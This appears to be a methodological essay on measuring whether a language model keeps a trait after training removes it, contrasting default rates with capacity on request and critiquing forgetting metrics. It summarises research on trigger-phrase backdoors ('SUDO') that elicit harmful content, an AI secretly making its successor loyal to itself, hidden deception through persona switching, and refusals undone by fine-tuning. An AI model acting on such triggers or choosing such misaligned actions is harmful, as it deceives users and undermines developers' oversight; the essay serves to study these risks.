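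Of the 40 original stories, 39 resolved their central conflict, but only 7 of the models' 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved. Most continuations came to a standstill, with the characters keeping their aims and waiting. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' continuations she neither accepts nor refuses.

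The Assistant's caution may not be the only cause. Other language models ran the world around the characters, and they may also have slowed the plot. The comparison without a persona kept the story so far, which the persona had already shaped. This probably explains why the "default" crossed a line in 66% of the cases where the persona called for it, so the persona may have contributed more than the comparison suggests. Because the default was measured in finished chat models, the experiment can't show which stage of training produced it or whether the models have lost the ability to write bolder characters.

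### Degrees of portrayal

Suppose the novelist asks for her dinner scene again after the developer has retrained the model, and this time the father shouts at his son from the first line to the last. A tester who checked only whether the scene contained cruelty would record that the capacity had survived. But the father in the original scene waited until the guests were listening. If no prompt can now get the model to write that kind of patient cruelty, it can no longer portray the character the novelist wanted.

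The capacity to portray a trait therefore comes in degrees, and the cued rate depends on the standard a judge applies. Suppose that 95 scenes in 100 contain a recognisably cruel father both before and after training, but the number in which he is cruel in the way the prompt describes falls from 70 to 20. The cued rate then stays the same under the looser standard but falls by more than two thirds under the stricter one.

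The moral questionnaire has the same problem. If Costa and Vicente had recorded only whether each persona agreed or disagreed, a tour guide who went from slight to strong agreement would have appeared unchanged. They detected the shift to the extremes because they used a six-point scale, and the inconsistency because they asked every question ten times. Similarly, a single cruel scene shows that a retrained model can still write some kind of cruel father, but testing whether it can write one as well as before requires repeated requests, a graded score and the same test on the model before retraining.

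## The inference from "can still portray it" to "is still disposed to it"

Suppose the retrained model passes that test, and its cruel fathers are as good as they ever were. Someone who distrusted the retraining could take this as proof that the model is still cruel. The argument would go like this:

1. The model once showed cruelty by default.
2. Later training lowered the default rate.
3. On request, the model still portrays cruelty.
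4. Therefore, the disposition to cruelty persists.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that a model which produces a trait on request is disposed to show it unasked. People rarely state this premise, perhaps because stating it makes it look implausible. A chat model that can write a cruel father can usually write a doting one too, so the premise implies that it is disposed to both, and to every other trait it can portray. In the two-persona example, training made cruelty rare by default, but the model still usually produced it on request.

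A successful portrayal is evidence for the disposition only to the extent that a model that kept the disposition is more likely to manage the portrayal than a model that lost it. If the chances are 99% and 95%, a success should move someone who started at even odds from 50% to about 51% confidence that the model kept the disposition. A failed portrayal would be more informative, leaving the same person about 83% confident that the model had lost it.

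### A model that never had the trait

Suppose a developer makes two copies of a pretrained model. She trains one on transcripts of abusive customer service, then trains both to be gentle. If both copies can write an equally convincing cruel father in a story, that ability isn't evidence that the transcripts had a lasting effect, since the copy that never saw them has it too and both could have learned it from novels.

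If the copy with the abusive history portrayed cruelty better, or needed less prompting to do so, that would show its early training had left a trace, but the trace might only be a skill. An actor who used to collect debts may be unusually good at playing menacing men without being a menacing person.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report a test that shows why the comparison matters. They wrote 4,174 scenarios in which an AI has to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to itself. When a system prompt told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When the prompt told it to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose, the figure was 99%. OpenAI presumably never trained GPT-5.2 to prefer disloyal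 successors, so the 99% is unlikely to be left over from such training. (Picking the misaligned option from a pair also takes much less skill than portraying a misaligned AI in a story.)

### Weak cues

Someone who accepts all this might still argue that the strength of the cue matters. A request to portray a cruel father is about as strong a cue as anyone could give. If the model also turns cruel when a user is merely curt, it seems much more disposed to cruelty. The odds formula supports this, since a weak cue can make a trait common only if the trait's odds were already substantial.

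In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that includes the necessary comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on everyday questions with answers in the voice of an evil, flattering or fabricating character. They then put malicious instructions in prompts that suited the character but did not assign a role. In one prompt, for example, they told the model that it saw itself as intellectually superior and ethically unconstrained, and asked why moral rules mattered only to the weak. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it contained harmful content someone could use.

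The versions with the evil character produced such content 76% of the time for Llama and 81% for Qwen. For the other two characters, the rates were between 45% and 81%. Given the same prompts, the original models did so 0% or 1% of the time. The prompts alone can't explain this difference, so the fine-tuning must have changed how readily the models respond to them.

This is much better evidence than a portrayal of a cruel father, but "ethically unconstrained" is not a weak cue. Su and colleagues also gave these models the characters without later training them away, so the experiment can't show that a trait survives training meant to remove it. Cruel responses to a weak cue, such as a curt message, count towards the default rate, as the harmful advice to rude users did in *Story Imprinting*.

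### Triggers

A trait might also stay hidden until a particular word or circumstance sets it off. Su and colleagues built models that behave this way, using 1,000 training examples for each of the three characters. In 500 of them, a trigger came before an ordinary question, such as one about a sore ankle, and the answer was in character. The other 500 had the same questions without the trigger, and the answers were harmless. The triggers included "persona: evil", "SUDO" and other rare words or short phrases.

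A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The trigger sharply raised the ratings for the trained trait but not for the others. Without it, the ratings stayed near those of an ordinary model. Su and colleagues also combined the trigger with prompts that suited the character and asked for harmful content. The models provided it 44% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and character. Without the trigger, they refused at least 92% of malicious requests.

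A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong with these models. Su and colleagues call the internal disposition the model's "character" and its visible expression a "persona", so on their account the character was present even when no trigger brought out the persona. If training could leave a trait in this state, the trait would persist even if the model rarely showed it in ordinary tests.

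But "SUDO" triggers malice without being a request for it. The phrase "persona: evil" is more doubtful, since it is close to a request, and an ordinary chat model might also respond by acting evil. To defend the inference, a tester would need a trigger that isn't a request for the trait and a comparison model that doesn't respond to it. The novelist's request meets neither condition. The models in this experiment also learned their good and bad behaviour together. The results show that training can create a hidden disposition, but not that training a model out of a trait usually leaves one.

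Measuring activity inside the network doesn't settle whether the model has the disposition. Su and colleagues found that activity along a direction associated with evil rose when the trigger was present, as did the behaviour, but they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Marks and colleagues describe research in which system prompts and examples of a trait moved activity along directions of this kind, just as training did. High activity may therefore mean that the model is inclined to be cruel, or only that someone has asked it to write a cruel character.

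### When a conditional tendency matters

A disposition can be conditional. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and the con man steals only when there is enough to steal. When the condition is itself a request for the trait, the model's behaviour is evidence of its capacity. Under any other condition, even a rare one, the behaviour is part of how the model treats people who wanted something else.

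Suppose a certain phrase makes a model respond cruelly 90% of the time, and the phrase turns up in one conversation in 10,000. This adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the default rate, so a test of a few thousand ordinary conversations would probably miss it. Yet a model with a million conversations a day would be cruel in about 90 of them. Someone who planted the phrase deliberately could use it as often as they liked, so its past frequency wouldn't predict how often the model would be cruel.

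A request can also come from someone other than the person it affects. If a shop's system prompt tells a model to flatter customers, the customers get flattery they never asked for. They have good reason to object, but the flattery is still evidence that the model can flatter when told to, and doesn't show that it would flatter them without the shop's instruction.

### When the trait returns after further training

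An old trait might also come back when a developer fine-tunes the model on something unrelated, as if the earlier training had only suppressed it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have a general tendency of this kind, which they call *elasticity*. Pretrained models resist moving away from the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and further fine-tuning makes them rebound towards it. The more deeply a developer has aligned a model, the faster it rebounds.

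Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a device for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Let $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_a$ measure how badly the model compresses its pretraining data and its alignment data (the examples that teach it good behaviour). Let $l$ be the amount of new data, as a fraction of the alignment data. When $l$ is small, they derive

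$$\frac{d\gamma_a}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_p}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion. The pretraining dataset is usually far larger than the alignment dataset, so $k$ is large, and new data damages the model's fit to the alignment data much faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

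They also report experiments on models of several types and sizes. Performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the models neared their pretraining behaviour, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. According to the summary of this work in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

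However, bad examples, unlike unrelated training, teach the behaviour that the test then looks for, so a rapid decline may show only that the model learns this behaviour quickly. The formula also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training, which the argument about persistence depends on.

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining changes the effect of harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. During pretraining, one had seen many extra documents about AIs behaving well, another had seen many about AIs behaving badly, and a third had seen very little about AI. All four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. If harmful fine-tuning produces bad behaviour regardless of what the model read earlier, that behaviour can't show that an earlier disposition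 survived.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on data that really was unrelated, 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The pretraining data was more than 100 times the size of the post-training data, so by the formula the models should have been prone to rebound, but they generally kept the rates of misaligned choices they had after post-training. This is one setup with fairly small models, and Ji and colleagues cite other work in which harmless fine-tuning did weaken safety training.

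If a trait returned under unrelated training, and did not appear in a comparison model given the same training, the early stage would have had a lasting effect on the model. A developer whose customers fine-tune the model would want to know that. But the fine-tuned model has different weights, so its behaviour doesn't establish that the model was cruel to anyone before fine-tuning.

### Something behind the Assistant

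Another defence of the inference is that the Assistant doesn't control the network. If something else in the network determines when the Assistant speaks and what it does, the Assistant's good behaviour may be a poor guide to the whole system.

Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe a range of views about how the network relates to the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent, which they call a "shoggoth", wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which persona speaks, or a human-like "actor" persona might play the Assistant and sometimes distort the part. The network might also follow a story in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt, though the Assistant never intends it.

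They give an example of deception without a deceitful persona. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training rewards the model for being knowledgeable but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the user would be misled. Someone who examined only the personas would miss the deception, which would show up in a count of the model's false denials.

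To support the idea of a hidden agent, a tester would need to find behaviour that serves the same goal across personas, or outside conversations, without a prompt asking for it. Marks and colleagues generally find little sign of this. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a programming file, much as a base model might. The coin-flip test is an exception, because the model's preferences affected text in the user's voice. But that result could mean either that the network has preferences of its own or that the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text.

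Seeing a model write a cruel father on request doesn't help to decide between these views, because a neutral simulator, a shoggoth and an actor would all write him.

### The opposite mistake

A model that no longer does something by default may still be able to do it. Su and colleagues trained models with triggers, and these models refused nearly all malicious requests without the trigger but often complied when it was present. A developer who relied on the refusals might release a model believing it could not give dangerous help. Training can damage a capacity, as it seems to have done in some models that play villains badly, but a developer can't tell from a low default rate whether it has.

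### Reading about misaligned AI

A similar inference goes from what a model has read to what it is disposed to do. For example, someone might infer that a model that reads thousands of stories about scheming AIs must become more inclined to scheme. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. They gave other models additional invented articles, papers and stories in which AIs face choices like those in the test and behave either well or badly. These additions made up about 1% of the text.

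All the models then went through the same post-training, which included about two million conversations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 scenarios based on articles about AI safety. The figures after post-training come from tests with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
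| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour added just after midtraining | 74% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |

The model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AIs did slightly worse than the baseline before post-training and clearly better after it. Tice and colleagues also tested both models on 1,503 scenarios from a textbook, for which they had written no matching documents. Both models made misaligned choices in 40% of these scenarios before post-training. Afterward, the rate was 15% for the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs and 31% for the baseline. Exposure to a trait in training therefore does not necessarily give a model a lasting disposition to show it.

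Timing seems to matter more than quantity. The models given the added documents only in midtraining or just after it were trained on about a tenth as many, yet they ended up worse than the baseline. So exposure can produce a disposition, but we can't predict even the direction of the effect from the amount of exposure.

Tice and colleagues suggest a possible explanation from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper was partly inspired by the finding that preference training had bypassed GPT-2's toxic vectors without removing them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if later training can't easily remove what a model has learned about toxicity, it might help for the model to represent toxicity more clearly from the start.

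Researchers pretrained small models of about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data. As the share of posts grew, the base models became more toxic. They also got better at recognising toxic text, and simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from their internal activity.

The proposed reason is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions to store them in, so rare concepts end up sharing directions with others. Li and colleagues measure this *entanglement* as

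$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1. In a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as they added more examples of it. If toxicity has a direction largely to itself, a researcher can push the network away from it without disturbing much else. In the larger models, steering against toxicity worked better when the training data had included some 4chan posts, although the benefit reversed when there were too many.

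Perhaps the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining likewise learned a clear concept of misalignment, which post-training could then act on. But Li and colleagues changed behaviour by prompting and steering, while Tice and colleagues changed the weights. The explanation also doesn't account for the sharp drop in this model's rate of misaligned choices early in midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still being trained on the added documents. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that drop.

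The results for good behaviour are evidence that a default can persist. After post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 13% of the time, versus 35% for the baseline, when the prompt contained only instructions on how to answer, with no mention of being helpful or harmless. The difference was mostly in choices like those in the scenarios. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

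These rates also come from stated choices between two options, where guessing would give 50%, so the baseline's 45% before post-training may reflect the lack of a firm tendency more than an inclination to misbehave. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Their study doesn't show whether the models' capacity to portray a misaligned AI changed. They report asking GPT-5.2 for misaligned choices, but don't report asking their own models, whose system prompts were neutral or encouraged good behaviour. The model trained on added documents about well-behaved AIs might portray a scheming one quite well, since many of those documents describe an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it.

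## Why measures of forgotten facts give wrong readings for dispositions

Further training often makes a network worse at something it learned earlier. Researchers have studied this problem, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, since at least 1989. They detect it with *forgetting measures*, which compare a model before and after further training to measure what it has lost. A developer might use these measures to check whether a model has lost its cruelty or kept its kindness. But researchers designed most of them for facts and skills. They can barely change when a model's default behavior changes a lot, and some give a high reading when it hasn't changed at all.

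### Accuracy before and after training

The simplest measure of forgetting is the difference between a model's test scores before and after further training. If a model answered 80% of a set of history questions correctly before the training and 70% afterwards, it seems to have forgotten some history. This measure assumes that every question has a right answer. When a user pastes in a clumsy poem, someone has to decide whether candour or lavish praise counts as correct. If further training stops a model from flattering users, the change counts as an improvement when the answer key rewards candour, but as forgetting when the key is the original model's answers.

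The comparison also assumes that the tester can help the model in any way that doesn't give the answer away. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made almost 30 comparisons between models before and after further training, using 12 public tests. Models specialised in programming seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a plain chat-style prompt, largely because they wrote code and put the answer inside it. They seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. The prompt with examples is the better test of facts, because examples about other questions can't supply a fact such as the date of a battle.

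Worked examples of honest or harmless behaviour, however, cue a model to behave that way. Harmon and colleagues recognise this problem with TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and SaladBench, a safety test. They describe both as measuring default behaviour, and they left both out of every comparison that involved a base model, because base models needed examples in the prompt. Such examples best reveal whether a model has kept a fact, but in these tests they would change the result from how often the model shows a behaviour by default to how often it does so when cued.

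A test of facts can also completely miss a change in a model's default behavior. For example, Costa and Vicente's misaligned models scored about as well on MMLU as they had before becoming misaligned.

### Counting the answers that changed

The main objection Harmon and colleagues have to test scores is that averages hide losses. A model that forgets one US president and learns another has the same score as before, but that doesn't help a user who asks about the first president. They therefore compare answers question by question. Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before further training and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be the same for its answer afterwards. Raw forgetting is the share of the $N$ questions that went from right to wrong:

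$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1 \text{ and } a_i^{\text{post}} = 0\}.$$

On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards would look like a forgotten fact. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. A guess is then wrong $k-1$ times out of $k$, so there is one lucky answer for every $k-1$ wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is $\bar{a}$, lucky answers make up $(1-\bar{a})/(k-1)$ of the total. They multiply this share by the share of wrong answers after training, and subtract the product:

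$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar{a}^{\text{post}}\big),\; 0\right).$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no answer goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is then 10%. Subtracting the chance term, 0.2/3 × 0.3 or 2%, gives adjusted forgetting of 8%. The paper gives about 6% for an example with these accuracies, which doesn't follow from its formulas. If a model guesses at random between two options both times, raw forgetting and the chance term are both 25%, so adjusted forgetting is zero, as it should be.

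The correction works much less well for a disposition. Suppose each item describes a situation and offers a kind option and an unkind one, and a model picks the kind option with probability 0.9 on every item, with each choice independent of the others. If a tester runs the model twice without training it in between, it will be kind the first time and unkind the second on 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of the items. The chance term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the formula gives 8% forgetting for a model that hasn't changed. A matching formula for answers that went from wrong to right gives an 8% gain.

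This happens because the formula assumes each answer is either known or guessed, and a tendency is neither. On factual questions with two options, a score of 90% would mean that the model knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of those right. The known answers would never change. The kind model has no fixed answers, since it is usually kind on every item and occasionally unkind on any of them. For an unchanged model that is kind with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, the formula gives $(1-p)(2p-1)$.

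| How often the unchanged model is kind | Right to wrong | Chance term | Adjusted forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

This error can also affect measures of forgotten facts. Suppose an unchanged model knows 80% of the answers and guesses on the same 20% of questions each time. A quarter of those guesses, or 5% of all answers, will go from right to wrong, and the chance term again removes only 1%. The formula treats a lucky guess as no more likely than any other right answer to be wrong the next time, but a model that had to guess an answer once will probably have to guess it again.

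The error for facts may be small in practice. Harmon and colleagues believe further training barely changed one of their models, INTELLECT-2, and its adjusted forgetting was only 1.3%. They sampled answers with moderate randomness, so this model must have given much the same answers each time.

How far the measure misreads a disposition depends on how much the model's choices vary between runs. A model that is always kind on 90 items and never kind on the other 10 would score 90%, but none of its answers would change between runs. This can make real results hard to interpret. In one group of tests, Harmon and colleagues combined TruthfulQA and SaladBench with MMLU questions on subjects such as moral disputes and business ethics. After further training on reasoning, the model OpenThinker3-7B had 8.7% adjusted forgetting and a 7.5% adjusted gain in this group. The estimated share of answers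 it got right without luck fell only from 50.0% to 48.5%. Training may have changed many of the model's answers in both directions, or the model may have been inconsistent all along. A second run of the original model would help distinguish between these explanations.

Averages suit dispositions better than they suit facts, because a default rate is itself an average. If a model is kind to one user with a clumsy poem and curt to the next, then does the reverse on another day, its tendency hasn't changed. An average can hide an important change, such as a model becoming crueller to grieving users and kinder to programmers, but separate averages for the two groups would reveal it. The formulas for losses and gains subtract the same chance term, so as long as neither result reaches zero, the difference between them is the change in average accuracy.

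A tester could remove the random flips by having the model always choose its most probable token. The unchanged model would then answer identically both times. But models that would have picked the kind option 60% or 90% of the time would now both pick it every time. The test would therefore detect nothing if training lowered the rate from 90% to 60%, but would show a complete reversal if training lowered it from 55% to 45%.

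### Loss on old text

Another way to look for forgetting is to see how well a model still predicts text from its earlier training. This needs no questions and no answer key. If the model gave a token the probability $p$, its *loss* on that token is $-\ln p$. The unit is the *nat*, and each additional nat means that the probability is smaller by a factor of about 2.72. A token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. For a passage of $T$ tokens, the loss is

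$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1}).$$

If the loss on an old passage rises after further training, the model now assigns the passage a lower probability, and the tester concludes that the model has forgotten something.

The formula measures how well the model predicts each token given all the earlier ones. Halfway through the novelist's dinner scene, the earlier tokens already describe how the father waited for the guests to listen and then took out the school report. Those words identify the character as well as any request could, so the formula measures most of the loss on an old passage under a strong cue.

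The mixture formula shows how much difference this makes. The numbers here are only illustrative. Take a passage of 300 tokens in the voice of the cruel persona, and suppose the model's other personas would almost never write it. The probability of the whole passage is then roughly the cruel persona's prior weight times the probability that this persona writes the passage:

$$P(\text{passage}) \approx P(c)\,P(\text{passage} \mid c).$$

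Suppose training cuts the persona's prior weight from 0.5 to 0.01 but leaves the persona itself intact. The default rate of cruelty falls fiftyfold. The passage also becomes 50 times less probable, so its total loss rises by $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats, however long the passage is. Spread over 300 tokens, that is 0.013 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.3% less probable on average.

Nearly all of the increase comes at the beginning of the passage. If each token is twice as probable from the cruel persona as from the others, the first ten tokens account for 3.8 of the 3.9 nats. After that, the retrained model predicts the passage almost as well as the original did. Testers usually average over thousands of tokens, so they will hardly notice the difference.

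Suppose instead that the prior weight stays at 0.5, but the model gets worse at writing the persona's cruelty, so the persona's loss rises by 0.05 nats per token. That adds 15 nats over the passage, nearly four times the increase from the lower prior weight, even though the model produces the persona as often as before. Loss on old text is therefore a reasonable way to look for damage to a capacity, but a poor way to look for a changed default.

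A developer who has trained a model not to be cruel may find that its loss on cruel text has barely changed and conclude that the training failed. This is the same mistake as inferring a disposition from a portrayal, because the loss measures how well the model predicts cruel text, not how likely it is to be cruel. The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. A developer checking whether fine-tuning has made a model unkind might measure its loss on old, kind conversations. Once the model has read a few kind sentences, it may still predict the rest well, so the loss could stay low even if the model now begins most of its own answers unkindly.

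### Reciting memorised passages

Some testers give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues it word for word. This test is sensible when the worry is that a model might reveal private information. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models such as GPT-2 can memorise sensitive information during pretraining.

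Verbatim recall has the same flaw as loss when it is used to measure a disposition, because the opening cues the persona. If each token of a 50-token opening favours the cruel persona by 2 to 1, together they favour it by about a million billion to 1. Cutting the persona's prior weight to 0.01 then makes no noticeable difference, so a model that is almost never cruel by default could still recite the father's speech in full.

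Reciting the speech wouldn't even show that the model can portray a cruel father, since it might only be copying. A model that had lost the exact wording of every cruel speech in its training data might still write a good new one.

### Facts that only looked forgotten

Fact scores can give wrong readings even when the question is about facts. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 200,000 invented people, each of whom had a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city where they worked. They trained a network from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, such as when Curtis Chase Emley was born. The questions taught the network how to answer but gave it no new facts. It couldn't have learned about these invented people anywhere else.

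The researchers then trained the network on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and its loss on them rose sharply. A tester using either measure would conclude that the network had forgotten most of what it had learned.

To find out whether the network had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies saved at different points, trained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A network should not be able to learn when Emley was born from the answers to other questions, so one that had really lost the tested facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training recovered to 96%. The recovered scores counted only complete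 answers, whereas the scores that had collapsed required only the first token to be right, so the comparison, if anything, understates the recovery.

Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They think performance depends on both a network's knowledge and its *task alignment*, meaning how well it applies that knowledge to the task. The early steps of the new training seem to have undone the task alignment. Those steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions, while later steps changed them in quite different directions. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised the network's final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%.

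Most of the change was in how the network responded by default to a question about one of the old people. This registered as lost knowledge in the accuracy score. However, the researchers recovered the facts with further training, though the experiment doesn't show that a prompt alone could have done so. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the facts were still available in the weights but may not have been accessible.

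They also report that a small amount of training made a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, and that a similarly small amount restored its refusals. The quick recovery suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests and write refusals, but it doesn't show that the model was still disposed to refuse before the researchers retrained it. Learning to refuse some requests can teach a model to refuse others, so its refusals could return even if the disposition had been lost. A network can't learn Emley's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a recovery test is much more informative about a fact than about a disposition.

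### What a model can do, will do, and how it does it

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) argues that most work on forgetting pays too much attention to facts. It sorts 28 existing tests into three groups. The "can" group covers what a model can do when prompted ideally, including knowledge, reasoning and handling rephrased questions or other languages. The "will" group covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers, how much information it gives and how long its answers are. The "how" group covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as producing a valid format or keeping a commitment made earlier in a conversation.

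They ran these tests on seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. They trained each model further on a mixture of general material and either legal or medical material. They trained some versions with instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers, and others with direct preference optimisation. Each result is the change from the original model's score. The table gives averages for two of the families after instruction fine-tuning on the legal mixture.

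| Group | Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Will | Responding when the question is missing | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Will | Covering the expected points | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Will | Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| How | Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| How | Keeping commitments across turns | −16.6% | −10.2% |

Default behaviours were among what changed most, which a test of knowledge alone would have missed. Qwen models were generally more stable, and their answers became only 3.4% shorter. But some of the worst declines were in competence, with Llama's multilingual scores falling by as much as 29.4%. The "how" group was still more stable than the others overall, despite the losses in the table.

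When Thede and colleagues matched the amount of data, its mix of subjects and the main training settings, scores fell by 12.7% on average after instruction fine-tuning but by only 2.7% after preference training. Preference training that followed instruction fine-tuning reversed some of the changes. For example, Llama's score for covering the expected points rose from 14.1% below the original model's to 4.8% above it.

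Thede and colleagues introduce their argument with Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion weights, after further training on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4%, and its score on a test of following instructions rose by 0.7%. Yet its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%, and its answers became 4.3% less verbose. The knowledge test missed a serious loss, but the largest drop was in the "can" group and the change in default behaviour was small by comparison, so this is not mainly an example of a changed disposition.

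CapTrack is a clear improvement on a single accuracy score. Across all its experiments, changes in one kind of score were usually only weakly related to changes in another, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21. This supports measuring many things separately. It is weaker evidence for CapTrack's three groups, since scores within a group may be no more closely related than scores from different groups.

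The "will" scores also have limits as measures of a disposition. They are relative changes, so a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% would both appear as −50%. Thede and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, which can hide or exaggerate a change in how often a model makes a particular choice. They also didn't pair each measurement of default behaviour with a request for that behaviour. Gemma's answers became much shorter, for example, but the length score doesn't show whether Gemma could still write answers of the old length if asked.

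### Is a changed default a kind of forgetting?

Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic change from the original model that harms its abilities, default behaviour or reliability. One practical reason for such a broad definition is that a customer who relied on detailed answers loses something when the model starts writing brief ones, whatever happened inside the network. Ordinary English also allows this broad use. When we say that a man who shouted at a waiter forgot his manners, we don't mean that he didn't know how to behave.

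When people say a computer program has forgotten something, though, they usually mean that it is gone. A developer who hears that a model has forgotten how to give detailed answers may collect thousands of examples to teach it again, even though one line in the system prompt might be enough. Someone who hears that a model has forgotten cruelty may wrongly believe that no user can get it to write anything cruel, when the novelist could do so in a minute.

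The broad definition also makes forgetting depend on what people want. Training a model out of flattery and training it out of kindness might both work by giving some personas more weight and others less, but only the loss of kindness would count as forgetting. Brief answers would be forgetting for a customer who wants detail and an improvement for one who doesn't. In one of the tests in the "will" group, Thede and colleagues cut the question off the end of a long prompt, and a model's score fell if it declined to respond, though some users might prefer a model that declines when the prompt contains no question. They acknowledge that some of the changes they measure are trade-offs that depend on the application. With facts, there is less room to disagree about what counts as forgetting, because a model that can no longer name the capital of Australia has lost something regardless of who uses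 it.

The word "forgetting" would be clearer if it applied only when testers can't find any prompt that brings back the fact or the portrayal. By that standard, a model that now gives candid opinions on clumsy poems but still gushes over them when asked to hasn't forgotten how to flatter.

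## Measuring the default and the capacity separately

Suppose a developer has trained a flattering model to be candid and wants to know what the training changed. She needs separate scores for how often the model still flatters without being asked and how well it can flatter on request. The simplest approach, which CapTrack doesn't take, is to measure both in the same situations, so that only the request differs.

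### The paired design

The developer should choose the situations before she sees any results. For example, she might collect 200 messages in which users share a poem, a business plan or some code and ask what the model thinks. If her customers mostly use the model with tools, most of the situations should involve tools.

She then samples several responses to each message, with the settings her customers use, and a judge rates each response for flattery. If the messages are a random sample of the conversations she cares about, the standard error of the default rate is

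$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)}.$$

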